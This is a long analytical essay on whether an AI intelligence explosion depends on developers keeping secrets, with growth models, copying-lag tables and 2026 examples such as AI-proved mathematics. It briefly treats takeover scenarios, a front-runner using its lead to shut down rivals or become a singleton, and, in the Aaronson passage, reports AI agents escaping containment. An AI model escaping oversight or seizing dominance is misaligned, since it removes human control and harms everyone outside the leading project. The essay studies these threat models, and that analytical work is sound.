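# Does an Intelligence Explosion Require Secrecy Among AI Developers, and Can Such Secrecy Last?

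## The argument and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress is far faster than human researchers could achieve alone. People have argued since the 1960s about whether one will happen and how fast it would go. Whether it would require secrecy is a less familiar question. Several companies are building advanced AI at once, they watch one another closely, and information leaks out of them. If an explosion could happen only while rivals didn't know about it, and nobody can keep rivals from finding out for long, then perhaps no explosion can happen at all. Whether that reasoning works depends on which benefits secrecy gives a developer. It might let the developer surprise outsiders, stay ahead of competitors, or avoid being stopped by them.

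### What an intelligence explosion is

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so it could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The argument depends on feedback, in which the product of the research can also carry out the research.

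Nearly thirty years later, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He reasoned that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, they will make still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. Vinge called this break in history the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

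Discussions that start from Good and Vinge tend to run together three properties: speed, unpredictability and the dominance of one party.

Everyone agrees that an intelligence explosion would be fast, but estimates of how fast differ widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in under ten years. Other writers mean something much faster. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recounts a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity by a fixed date. If intelligence I grows in proportion to itself (dI/dt = kI) and doubles every two years, a thousandfold gain takes twenty years. For I to reach infinity by a fixed date, its growth rate must rise more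 than proportionally with I, as in dI/dt = kI². Even if the infinity is not taken literally, most of the gain on such a curve comes in the last few weeks, so a developer might have only a short period to conceal.

An intelligence explosion could be unpredictable even if developers kept nothing secret. The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* entry describes how the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided thinking about the Singularity into schools. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from past progress in computing and dates the Singularity to 2045, which makes it fast but foreseeable. Vinge reasoned that predicting an agent requires being at least as clever as it is, so nobody can predict what will happen after something cleverer than humans arrives. Good made a similar point about machines designed by other machines: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge thought that the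 triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, although they would have had access to all of the project's documents.

Neither definition mentions dominance by one developer. Good describes machines leaving humans behind, which does not imply that one developer would leave the others behind. Vinge pictured a race among many competitors, in which the advantages of automation were so compelling that a law against it would only let somebody else get there first.

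The word "singularity" has since become too vague to be much use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that the world is now in it. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), that current models cannot change themselves while they run, and that making one smarter takes another training run, which people start. Their objection is fair against Altman's use of the word but weaker against an intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. AI systems already do some of that work. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the benchmark scores of models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had risen 1.9 times as fast since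 October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR credited most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. The feedback that Good described has started, although the speedup is much smaller than he or Vinge had in mind.

### The five steps

The argument against an explosion runs as follows.

1. An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that others cannot foresee.
2. Developers who see a rival's work can foresee its progress, and so match it or stop it.
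3. So an explosion requires that they cannot see it.
4. Networked information makes such ignorance unsustainable.
5. So there will be no explosion.

Networked information here means the flow of facts, documents, rumours and falsehoods through the internet, professional contacts, public records and commercial sensing such as satellite imaging.

No canonical text states the whole argument. Its parts come from different people, some of whom would reject the conclusion. Vinge, for example, observed that ideas were spreading ever faster, and that radical ones that had once taken decades to catch on now took about eighteen months. He listed this among the symptoms that the Singularity was getting closer, although it seems to support the fourth step.

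The part about leaks appears in *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the user snarles. A singleton is a single power that rules over most of humanity, and snarles feared that a group with a large enough head start in AI could become one. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out that this is less plausible in a close race among many competitors. Snarles added that if private organisations tried to keep their innovations secret, one might hope that hackers or insiders would release the essential breakthroughs before anyone got too far ahead. The post gives no evidence for this hope, and its main subject is the danger of secret advances in codebreaking once everyone has powerful AI. A commenter comes closer to the "stop it" half of the second step, arguing that a sudden runaway is implausible and that the existence of several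 powers with comparable AI would deter a slow one. Another commenter briefly objects that a single group that declined to share could still become the singleton, and nobody in the thread answers the objection.

The argument's logic is mostly sound, and most of the difficulty lies in its wording. The opening definition makes unforeseeability part of what an explosion is. If an explosion instead means only that AI improves AI very fast, it could happen in full public view, and the argument would rule out only an unforeseen one. The claim about rivals also treats several separate abilities as one. A company might see a competitor's results and correctly forecast the next year, yet lack the chips to match that competitor or any lawful way to stop it. Even if the company could catch up, doing so would add to the rapid progress, which would end only if a rival intervened.

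"Unsustainable" has to be defined relative to a length of time. Suppose rivals take a time D to find out what the front-runner is doing and a further time R to respond. Let T be the time from the start of the explosion until rivals can no longer catch or stop the front-runner. The argument works only if D + R is less than T, so it is not enough to show that secrets get out eventually. If rivals respond by matching the front-runner, D + R is roughly the copying lag, the calendar time between one developer reaching a capability and a rival matching it. With a copying lag of four months, rivals would catch a front-runner who needed two years, but not one who needed six weeks.

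Some philosophers, including David Thorstad, doubt that an intelligence explosion will occur. They argue that good ideas become harder to find and research yields less as a field advances. The argument from secrecy is a separate reason for doubt, since it could succeed even if machine intelligence could grow as fast as Good supposed.

### Four kinds of secret

A developer can try to hide a project's existence, its models' capabilities, the methods used to make them, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A rival that learns the project exists has reason to look harder or start a competing one. If it learns how capable the models are, it can make a forecast and perhaps warn a government. Knowing the methods would help it catch up faster, partly by showing which experiments aren't worth repeating, but it would still need the chips and staff. A rival with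 the weights and enough computing power could run the model without having to develop it.

These are hard to rank from least to most damaging because one does not necessarily include another. A thief who takes the weights gets today's model but may not know how to train the next one. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can still keep the training methods private. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, can help a rival who has neither the weights nor the methods.

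Two accidents at Anthropic show how a company can lose one secret while keeping others. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) found descriptions of an unannounced model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that the company had left public. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and called it the most capable it had built. Competitors now knew that Mythos existed and roughly how good it was, but they could not run it from a description. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a second accident days later, the release of the code behind Claude Code, a product built around Anthropic's models. That exposed some of the company's engineering but not the model weights.

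Anthropic has also deliberately drawn such a line. When METR published its estimate in November 2026, the public learned the pace of progress and that Anthropic had several strong internal models (models that a developer uses but has not released). The company redacted what was driving the speed-up. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that sharing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". McCandlish evidently accepts something like the second step of the argument as it applies to methods, but thinks that disclosing only the pace gives much less away. This is the judgement of one insider with a stake in the matter, but it suggests that "seeing a rival's work" covers cases with very different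 consequences.

### Local and shared explosions

In a local explosion, one developer leaves all others far behind, while in a shared explosion, many developers advance rapidly together because improvements spread among them. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length which to expect. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with countries. Although knowledge leads to more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote the paper, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. By contrast, genetic improvements in early humans did not spread to chimpanzees, and the gap between them kept widening.

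Yudkowsky then describes two extremes. At the local end, there are few leading projects, their designs differ so much that one project's improvements are of little use to another, and they do not publish most of their research. At the shared end (Yudkowsky's word is "global"), there are many projects with similar designs, and owners earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to themselves, so few innovations stay secret. Secrecy is therefore one of several features of the local case, and some of these features could be present without the others.

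The local case also shows why a lead, meaning how far the front-runner is ahead, must be specified as a lead in time or in capability. In Yudkowsky's example, the nearest competitor is seven days behind. If capability doubles once a year, the front-runner is about 1.3% more capable. If capability doubles every day, the front-runner is 128 times as capable, and Yudkowsky imagines it using that advantage to shut down or restrict everyone else.

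Yudkowsky leaned towards a local explosion, mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh the other variables. In the extreme case, where a trick yields superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, the runner-up is very unlikely to find the same trick in that time, whatever anybody publishes. Computer chess moved Yudkowsky some way towards Hanson, because open-source programs had sped up progress by letting developers borrow one another's improvements. The example also complicates the five-step argument, since a breakthrough that spreads from one laboratory to ten others makes a local explosion less likely but may bring a shared one closer.

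## Does surprise depend on rivals being kept ignorant?

The five-step argument starts from a definition of an intelligence explosion as rapid progress that others cannot foresee. These others could be the public or rival developers, and once machines do most of the designing, even the developer may not know what is coming. They may fail to foresee when an advance will come, how fast progress will go, what the discoveries will be or what they will lead to. Secrecy makes some of these much harder to foresee but makes almost no difference to others. A rival who doesn't know that a project exists will struggle to guess when it will finish, but even people inside the project can't describe a discovery before it is made.

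### Surprise with nothing hidden

The philosopher Karl Popper built a general argument on that last point in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today, along with the reasons for believing it, would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought the same limit applied to any predictor of its own future results, including a calculating machine. The limit doesn't depend on secrecy, since a company that published every result on the day it came in still couldn't publish next year's.

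However, the argument is about the content of discoveries, which forecasters often don't need to know. Popper himself accepted that economists, for instance, could predict that certain developments would occur under certain conditions. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, plotted the ratings of chess programs and found nearly a straight line over more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Somebody who knew nothing about how the programs worked could have forecast the next decade's ratings by extending the line. The speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* similarly extrapolated the length of task that AI models can complete. It was doubling about every seven months, which implied that models would be able to complete a full day of intellectual work, at a 50% success rate, in early 2027.

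Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports the same split between rate and content. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Dario Amodei*, what had changed most in three years. He answered that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction that code took.

Extending a trend with a ruler assumes a constant slope, but an intelligence explosion is a change of slope. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic describes such a change. Forecasting what comes next requires knowing how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and there is little past data on that. So the reply to Popper is good for the years before an explosion but weaker for the explosion itself.

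Vinge's argument that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own doesn't depend on secrecy either. But an outcome is often easier to predict than the steps towards it. A club player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can confidently expect to lose. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, whatever openings they choose.

That works because everyone knows what a chess player is trying to do. I think Vinge's argument holds when an observer doesn't know a machine's aims, because the observer then can't predict the outcome either. If the developer doesn't know the aims, a rival can't learn them by spying on the developer.

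The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected to Vinge that if a singularity is a point beyond which prediction fails, the stock market has always been one, since nobody can predict it, and the word describes nothing special. The example also bears on secrecy, because share prices are so hard to predict partly as a result of being public. If traders could tell from public information that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise today.

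Research has no such mechanism. If everybody expects a company to double its models' abilities next year, that expectation doesn't prevent it from happening. Even the market has some predictable features, such as how much prices tend to swing in a typical year. Szabo's example therefore shows that something can be fully public and still unpredictable, but it is a poor guide to how predictable AI progress would be.

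### A laboratory that broadcasts everything

Suppose a laboratory published all of its work in real time, including code, failed experiments, staff messages, chip orders, and the weights of each model as training produced them. Rivals would know exactly what its current models could do. They could probably predict when the next model would arrive, to within weeks, from the chip orders and the training schedule. They could also estimate how good it would be from the laboratory's records of how performance rises with computing power.

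This would tell them much more than they know now. Patel pointed out to Amodei that such trends were once well known to the public, but that no equivalent is publicly known for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI has recently taken a small step towards broadcasting. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, it published its base models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) over time and suggested using it to follow progress.

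But rivals watching the stream could not learn anything that the laboratory didn't know. Its own researchers would still have to wait to find out which experiments worked and what the next model was good at. They can also misjudge models they already have. "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI," OpenAI's Noam Brown told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, which implies that the company had underestimated its AI at least once.

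People can also see all the ingredients of a discovery and still not foresee it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognized that its central mechanism, attention, was useful. If Douglas is right, the whole field spent two years overlooking a design it could have worked out from published research.

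Rivals would also disagree about what the stream meant. Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, lists several possible explanations for METR's finding about Anthropic. It might reflect a one-time jump, benchmarks near their ceiling, developers tuning their models to the metrics, or a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning. Some of these imply that the speed-up will fade. A full broadcast would confirm or rule out a few of them, since insiders know where their computing power went, but it wouldn't show whether a jump will recur. Forecasters who know the field well already disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

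When AI does the research, humans may also be unable to follow even a complete public record of it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed a 166-page proof by OpenAI's models to be correct but had so far learned very little from it. Rivals could have their own models read the stream. If the stream included the weights, they could also run each new model without understanding it or having foreseen it. The second step of the argument says that developers who see a rival's work can foresee its progress "and so" match it, but in this case they could match it without foreseeing it.

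### A secret project with an expected result

In the opposite case, a hidden project produces roughly what outsiders were waiting for, as the wartime atomic bomb project did for some physicists. A recent example is the proof that NPR described, which settles the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had solved it.

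The announcement caused an uproar, but the choice of problem was no surprise. "Everyone agreed that this would be the next one that got solved," the mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR. A rough forecast of the date had also been public. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press coverage later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. His estimate was off by a few months, and a different company solved the problem.

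Mayland found it hard to decide whether to believe Hassabis. He gave a 40% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, while the median for both experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) was about 20%. Part of the gap may be because the question required the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. Still, Mayland had expected the others to give more weight to Hassabis's statement.

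Outsiders did not foresee the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had been pursuing the same broad approach as OpenAI, which Buckmaster said "almost nobody" was working on. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, OpenAI began its effort only after it heard rumours of an Anthropic one. Szabo's market does resemble AI research in this respect, because a competitor reacted to information and so changed the event that people were trying to forecast. Partial knowledge of a rival helped to cause the surprise, whereas the second step assumes that knowing more about rivals makes the future easier to predict.

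### How release dates make smooth progress look sudden

Secrecy can also create surprise when progress is smooth, because outsiders see a developer's progress only when it releases something. Suppose the length of task a company's models can complete doubles every *d* months. If the company releases a model every four months, each one can complete tasks 2^(4/d) times as long as the last one could.

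| Doubling time inside the company | Step that outsiders see at each release |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26-fold |
| 6 months | 1.59-fold |
| 4 months | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 2.52-fold |
| 2 months | 4-fold |

If a company releases a model every four months and the doubling time for capability falls from twelve months to two, customers used to improvements of about a quarter will receive a model four times as capable as the one before, even though capability inside the company rose without a sudden jump. In the extreme case, where the whole change happens just after a release, outsiders who extrapolate the old trend will underestimate the next model by a factor of about 3.2.

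The company could prevent most of this surprise without releasing anything sooner. If it published monthly test results for its internal models, outsiders would see a 1.41-fold gain after the first month instead of the 1.06-fold gain they expected. The result would be a third higher than their forecast, and they would have three more months to correct it before the release. The company could also release models more often. With a two-month doubling time, a new model every 20 days would bring the gain per release back to 1.26-fold.

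The five-step argument is about what rivals know, but this kind of secrecy works less well on rivals than on the public. Rivals have internal models too, and if similar methods are speeding up their own research, they can guess that the same is happening elsewhere.

### Who was surprised by the mathematics of 2026

AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 is a fairly good test of how far surprise depends on hidden information, because so much of it happened in public. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the sequence. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Navier–Stokes followed in September, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a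 conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, but the timing of the proof surprised almost everyone.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that shortly before the proof was announced, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected it in 2035. Their forecast in July had been in the 2040s, so they had moved in the right direction but far too slowly. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said 35 days before the announcement that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Claude did no better when asked about success within 40 days, putting the chance at 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

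This last case poses a difficulty for anyone who hopes that machines will forecast when people no longer can. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear how well that skill carries over to less conventional ones.

Some of the relevant evidence was hidden. Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. The public evidence about Claude and this problem was also misleading. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described an earlier attempt, reported on Anthropic's blog, in which Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a related question.

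But secrecy explains only a little of the error. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had published, and ends 41 days later. If he had broadcast every step, forecasters would have had about six weeks' warning, but Tao's guess was off by 24 years. Earlier news of the unreleased model's strength might have helped more, but it probably would not have closed most of that gap.

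A few people got the date right or nearly right. In July, a Twitter user named Myk predicted that the hypothesis would fall on 21 November, a day after the announcement. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem would fall the following February, so I wouldn't read much into it, and with thousands of predictions, some will be right by luck. After the proof, people seem to have overcorrected. Within about a week, a real-money market on whether anyone would resolve another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which thezvi considered an overreaction.

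Two months before the Riemann proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that people were explaining away publicly visible evidence. He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics like him said a superintelligence would not emerge from a basement without warning. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment and AI solving Millennium problems. By September both had happened publicly, and people who had once named them as reasons to panic were naming new reasons instead.

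Patel's change of mind shows how much it can take for public evidence to persuade someone. On the Limitless Podcast he had given a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, a week before the Riemann announcement, he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and that he expected superintelligence by 2030.

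Months earlier, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel had already said that AI had advanced faster in mathematics than in any other field. He later changed his mind about what that progress implied, coming to think that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does best, in which a system tries enormous numbers of ideas on a well-defined problem and can check whether each one works.

Patel may also have had help from insiders. HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes an interview in which he describes an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, based on inside information the employee couldn't discuss. It is hard to tell how much this influenced him. But the figures near the start of his essay were public. Besides METR's report, he cites numbers that OpenAI and Anthropic had published in September. OpenAI disclosed that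 the heaviest AI users among its researchers had gone from using about $1,000 a day of internal coding agents to over $7,000 a day in one summer. Anthropic stated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

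## Does one developer's lead depend on hiding its work?

Foreseeing the front-runner's progress does not guarantee that a rival can keep up with it. The five-step argument assumes that developers who see a competitor's work will match it. On that assumption, a front-runner has to hide its work to stay ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008.

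### A firm that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool. The firm has chosen a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on a burst of such improvement. It might sell a few minor patents along the way, but it would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

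The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools and then ran a team that tried it for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective without thousands of smaller ones. These usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a firm that cuts itself off from that community may slow its own progress.

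Engelbart is an imperfect test of UberTool because he demonstrated his tools in public. His case shows that a head start in tools for making tools does not always lead to compounding gains. But his team never became radically productive, so we can't tell from his case whether copying by others would have stopped gains from compounding.

Hanson then listed fifteen factors that influence how far the best competitor in a field outdoes the rest. One is "Info Leaks." The more competitors can learn about one another's efforts, the more they will copy the best, and the smaller the differences will be. Shared standards strengthen this effect, because a firm whose designs resemble the leader's can make better use of what it learns. But many factors have little to do with information. One firm may simply have more resources, and winning once may bring it even more. Quality may also depend on a few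 crucial choices, so that one good choice puts a firm far ahead. By this list, a firm could dominate even if its competitors could see its work, though leaks make that less likely.

Hanson thought the gains from major advances had come to spread more evenly mainly because information had become much leakier. The form of life we belong to seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. According to notes of a conversation with Hanson published by Open Philanthropy (2016), early humans also won decisively, because other species could neither copy their innovations nor benefit from them through trade. The first farmers and the first industrial countries gained a large advantage too, but others soon copied them or traded with them. Hanson thought the increase in leaks boded well for the future. If he is right, the next jump should be worldwide as well, unless new barriers to sharing arise.

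Yudkowsky accepted the listed factors but thought the list left out the important one, which he called recursivity. This is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. A better computer mouse helps an engineer only slightly in designing the next mouse, but a better AI researcher could help a great deal in designing the next one. He thought recursivity, together with earlier gains making later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He also expected AI projects to share less than Engelbart had, because competitors who see themselves as racing for a single prize have less reason to help one another.

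Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build on their own gains more than human teams with tools do. He estimated a chance of under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he believed Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

The two positions are easier to compare when one equation includes the main factors of both. Leaks determine how much later the rivals arrive, and recursivity determines how much the leader achieves in that time.

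### What a fixed copying lag is worth

Suppose that the leader's capability doubles every *d* months and that rivals copy everything it does after *L* months. If the leader starts at A₀, its capability after *t* months is A₀ × 2^(t/d). The rivals are where the leader was *L* months ago, at A₀ × 2^((t−L)/d). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage in capability:

2^(L/d)

The exponent is the number of doublings that the leader gets through in one copying lag.

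| Doubling time | Copying lag of 1 month | Copying lag of 3 months | Copying lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 week | about 20 | about 8,000 | about 67 million |

If rivals take three months to copy a leader's work, a leader whose capability doubles every year is only about 1.2 times as capable as they are. If its capability doubles every month, the same lag makes it eight times as capable, even though rivals see just as much of its work and copy it just as quickly.

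The formula also suggests that information could have spread slowly in Hanson's history and still prevented domination. If an industrial economy doubles every twenty years, a country that adopts the new machines ten years late is behind by a factor of only 1.4. But Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth that the economy would double every week to every month after the next one. If it doubles every week, a three-month delay amounts to thirteen doublings. So the even spread of farming and industry is a good precedent only if copying speeds up about as much as growth does. A defender of Hanson could answer that copying probably would speed up that much, since an economy could hardly double every week unless its parts were learning from one another very quickly.

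The size of an eightfold lead also depends on how capability is measured. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so programs whose ratings rise in a straight line are improving exponentially by the other measure. Similarly, a developer might be eight times ahead on one scale and only a few points ahead on another. A lead in time doesn't have this problem. A lead in capability doesn't mean much unless it is measured in something useful, such as how much research the developer's AI systems can do.

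Even then, eight times the research labour would probably produce less than eight times the progress, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The growth models that Ord reviews account for this by raising labour to a power λ, which is at most one. If λ were one half, eight times the labour would produce about 2.8 times the progress.

### Growth that heads for a finite date

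So far the doubling time has been constant, but in an intelligence explosion it would shrink. In the extreme case, dA/dt = kA², capability is A = 1/(k(t\*−t)), where t\* is the date at which it becomes infinite. A rival with copying lag *L* is at 1/(k(t\*−t+L)), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

1 + L/(t\*−t)

With a lag of three months, that factor rises from 1.25 a year before the date to 2 at three months, 14 at one week and about 92 at one day. A shorter lag only postpones the separation. Rivals who copied everything within an hour would still be behind by a factor of 61 with a minute to go. The same thing happens on any curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date, because the leader passes every finite level before then, while the rivals are still at a level the leader had reached *L* months earlier. Publishing everything would not prevent the separation unless copying took no time.

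Ord models AI progress as a loop in which each system helps to build the next, and calls the length of one cycle the generation time. In this model, capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if the gains from all the cycles add up without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so capability doesn't reach infinity by any finite date. The same is true if every cycle takes at least a week, however much capability each one adds.

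Ord gives an example that meets both conditions, a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total. With three months left in the leader's four years, a rival three months behind would have half the leader's computing speed.

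Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could shrink this way. Some improvements take seconds, such as changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and they would soon run out without the slow ones. Ord therefore expects that even if growth becomes faster than exponential, it normally won't be on course to become infinite at a finite date. Rivals couldn't tell from the leader's results whether it was on such a course, because growth over any limited period is compatible with either outcome.

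A lead in capability can grow without limit even if capability never becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens if the doubling time keeps falling towards zero, because the leader then fits more and more doublings into each copying lag. A lower limit on the doubling time caps the lead. Ord finds it plausible that AI research would pass from exponential growth at human speed to much faster exponential growth at machine speed, then level off as capability approaches a ceiling. Suppose the doubling time falls from twelve months to one and the copying lag stays at three months. The leader's advantage then rises from 1.2-fold to eightfold and stays there while the fast growth lasts. Rivals reach the ceiling three months after the leader, and the advantage disappears. A leader that wanted to make its advantage permanent would have to use it before then.

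### Copying may speed up as well

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the copying lag, *L*, is fixed. Copying is a kind of research, so AI can help with it. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the leader's advantage doesn't change. For example, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as its rivals with a three-month lag and yearly doubling, and also with a lag of about a week and monthly doubling.

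In 2008 Yudkowsky warned against extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) past the point where human engineers no longer drive it. His warning also applies to the time rivals take to copy a developer's work. That time now depends largely on how fast human teams work, so it is a poor guide to how long copying will take when AI does most of it.

The rival would, however, be copying with weaker AI than the leader uses to invent. Suppose that copying an advance takes a fraction *c* of the work of making it, and that the leader's capability A follows dA/dt = kA² as before. While the rival is behind, its capability B follows dB/dt = (k/c)B². If A and B are the starting values, the leader's capability would become infinite after a time 1/(kA), and the rival's, if it could go on copying, after c/(kB). So the rival catches up only if A/B is less than 1/c at the start. If copying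 takes half the work of inventing, the rival will catch a leader who starts out less than twice as capable, but not one who starts out more than twice as capable. Under ordinary exponential growth, the rival would eventually catch up however far behind it started, because it grows faster as long as copying takes less work than inventing.

In this model, hiding work raises *c*, which reduces the head start a leader needs to escape. If rivals see nothing and must reinvent everything, *c* is 1 and any initial lead is enough. If they can see everything and copying takes a tenth as much work as inventing, the leader must start out more than ten times as capable as its rivals. A developer with a large enough head start could therefore publish all of its work and still escape.

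If a rival steals the leader's model weights, or the leader publishes them, the gap in models can close in a day, however long copying took before. It starts to reopen as soon as the leader improves on that model, at a speed that depends partly on computing power. In the growth models that Ord reviews, the rate of progress scales with computing power raised to the exponent λ. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the leader's computing power would progress a tenth as fast if λ is 1, and about a third as fast if λ is one half.

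### Matching a capability without catching the leader

Computing power also matters when nobody steals anything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how capabilities spread as computing becomes more efficient. A developer's money buys computing operations, which its algorithms turn into performance. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same money buys more performance each year.

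Improvements in efficiency have two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance. An improvement that lets a small developer reach last year's best performance therefore also lets the biggest spender reach a new level. In the basic version of the model, every developer benefits equally from each improvement, so none has a secret advantage in its methods. The biggest spenders still reach each new capability first, and the others reach it later.

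The second step of the five-step argument leaves out this distinction. Rivals may match everything the leader has done so far without ever catching up with its current work. On this account, a lead can last for years without secrecy, as long as the leader keeps spending more.

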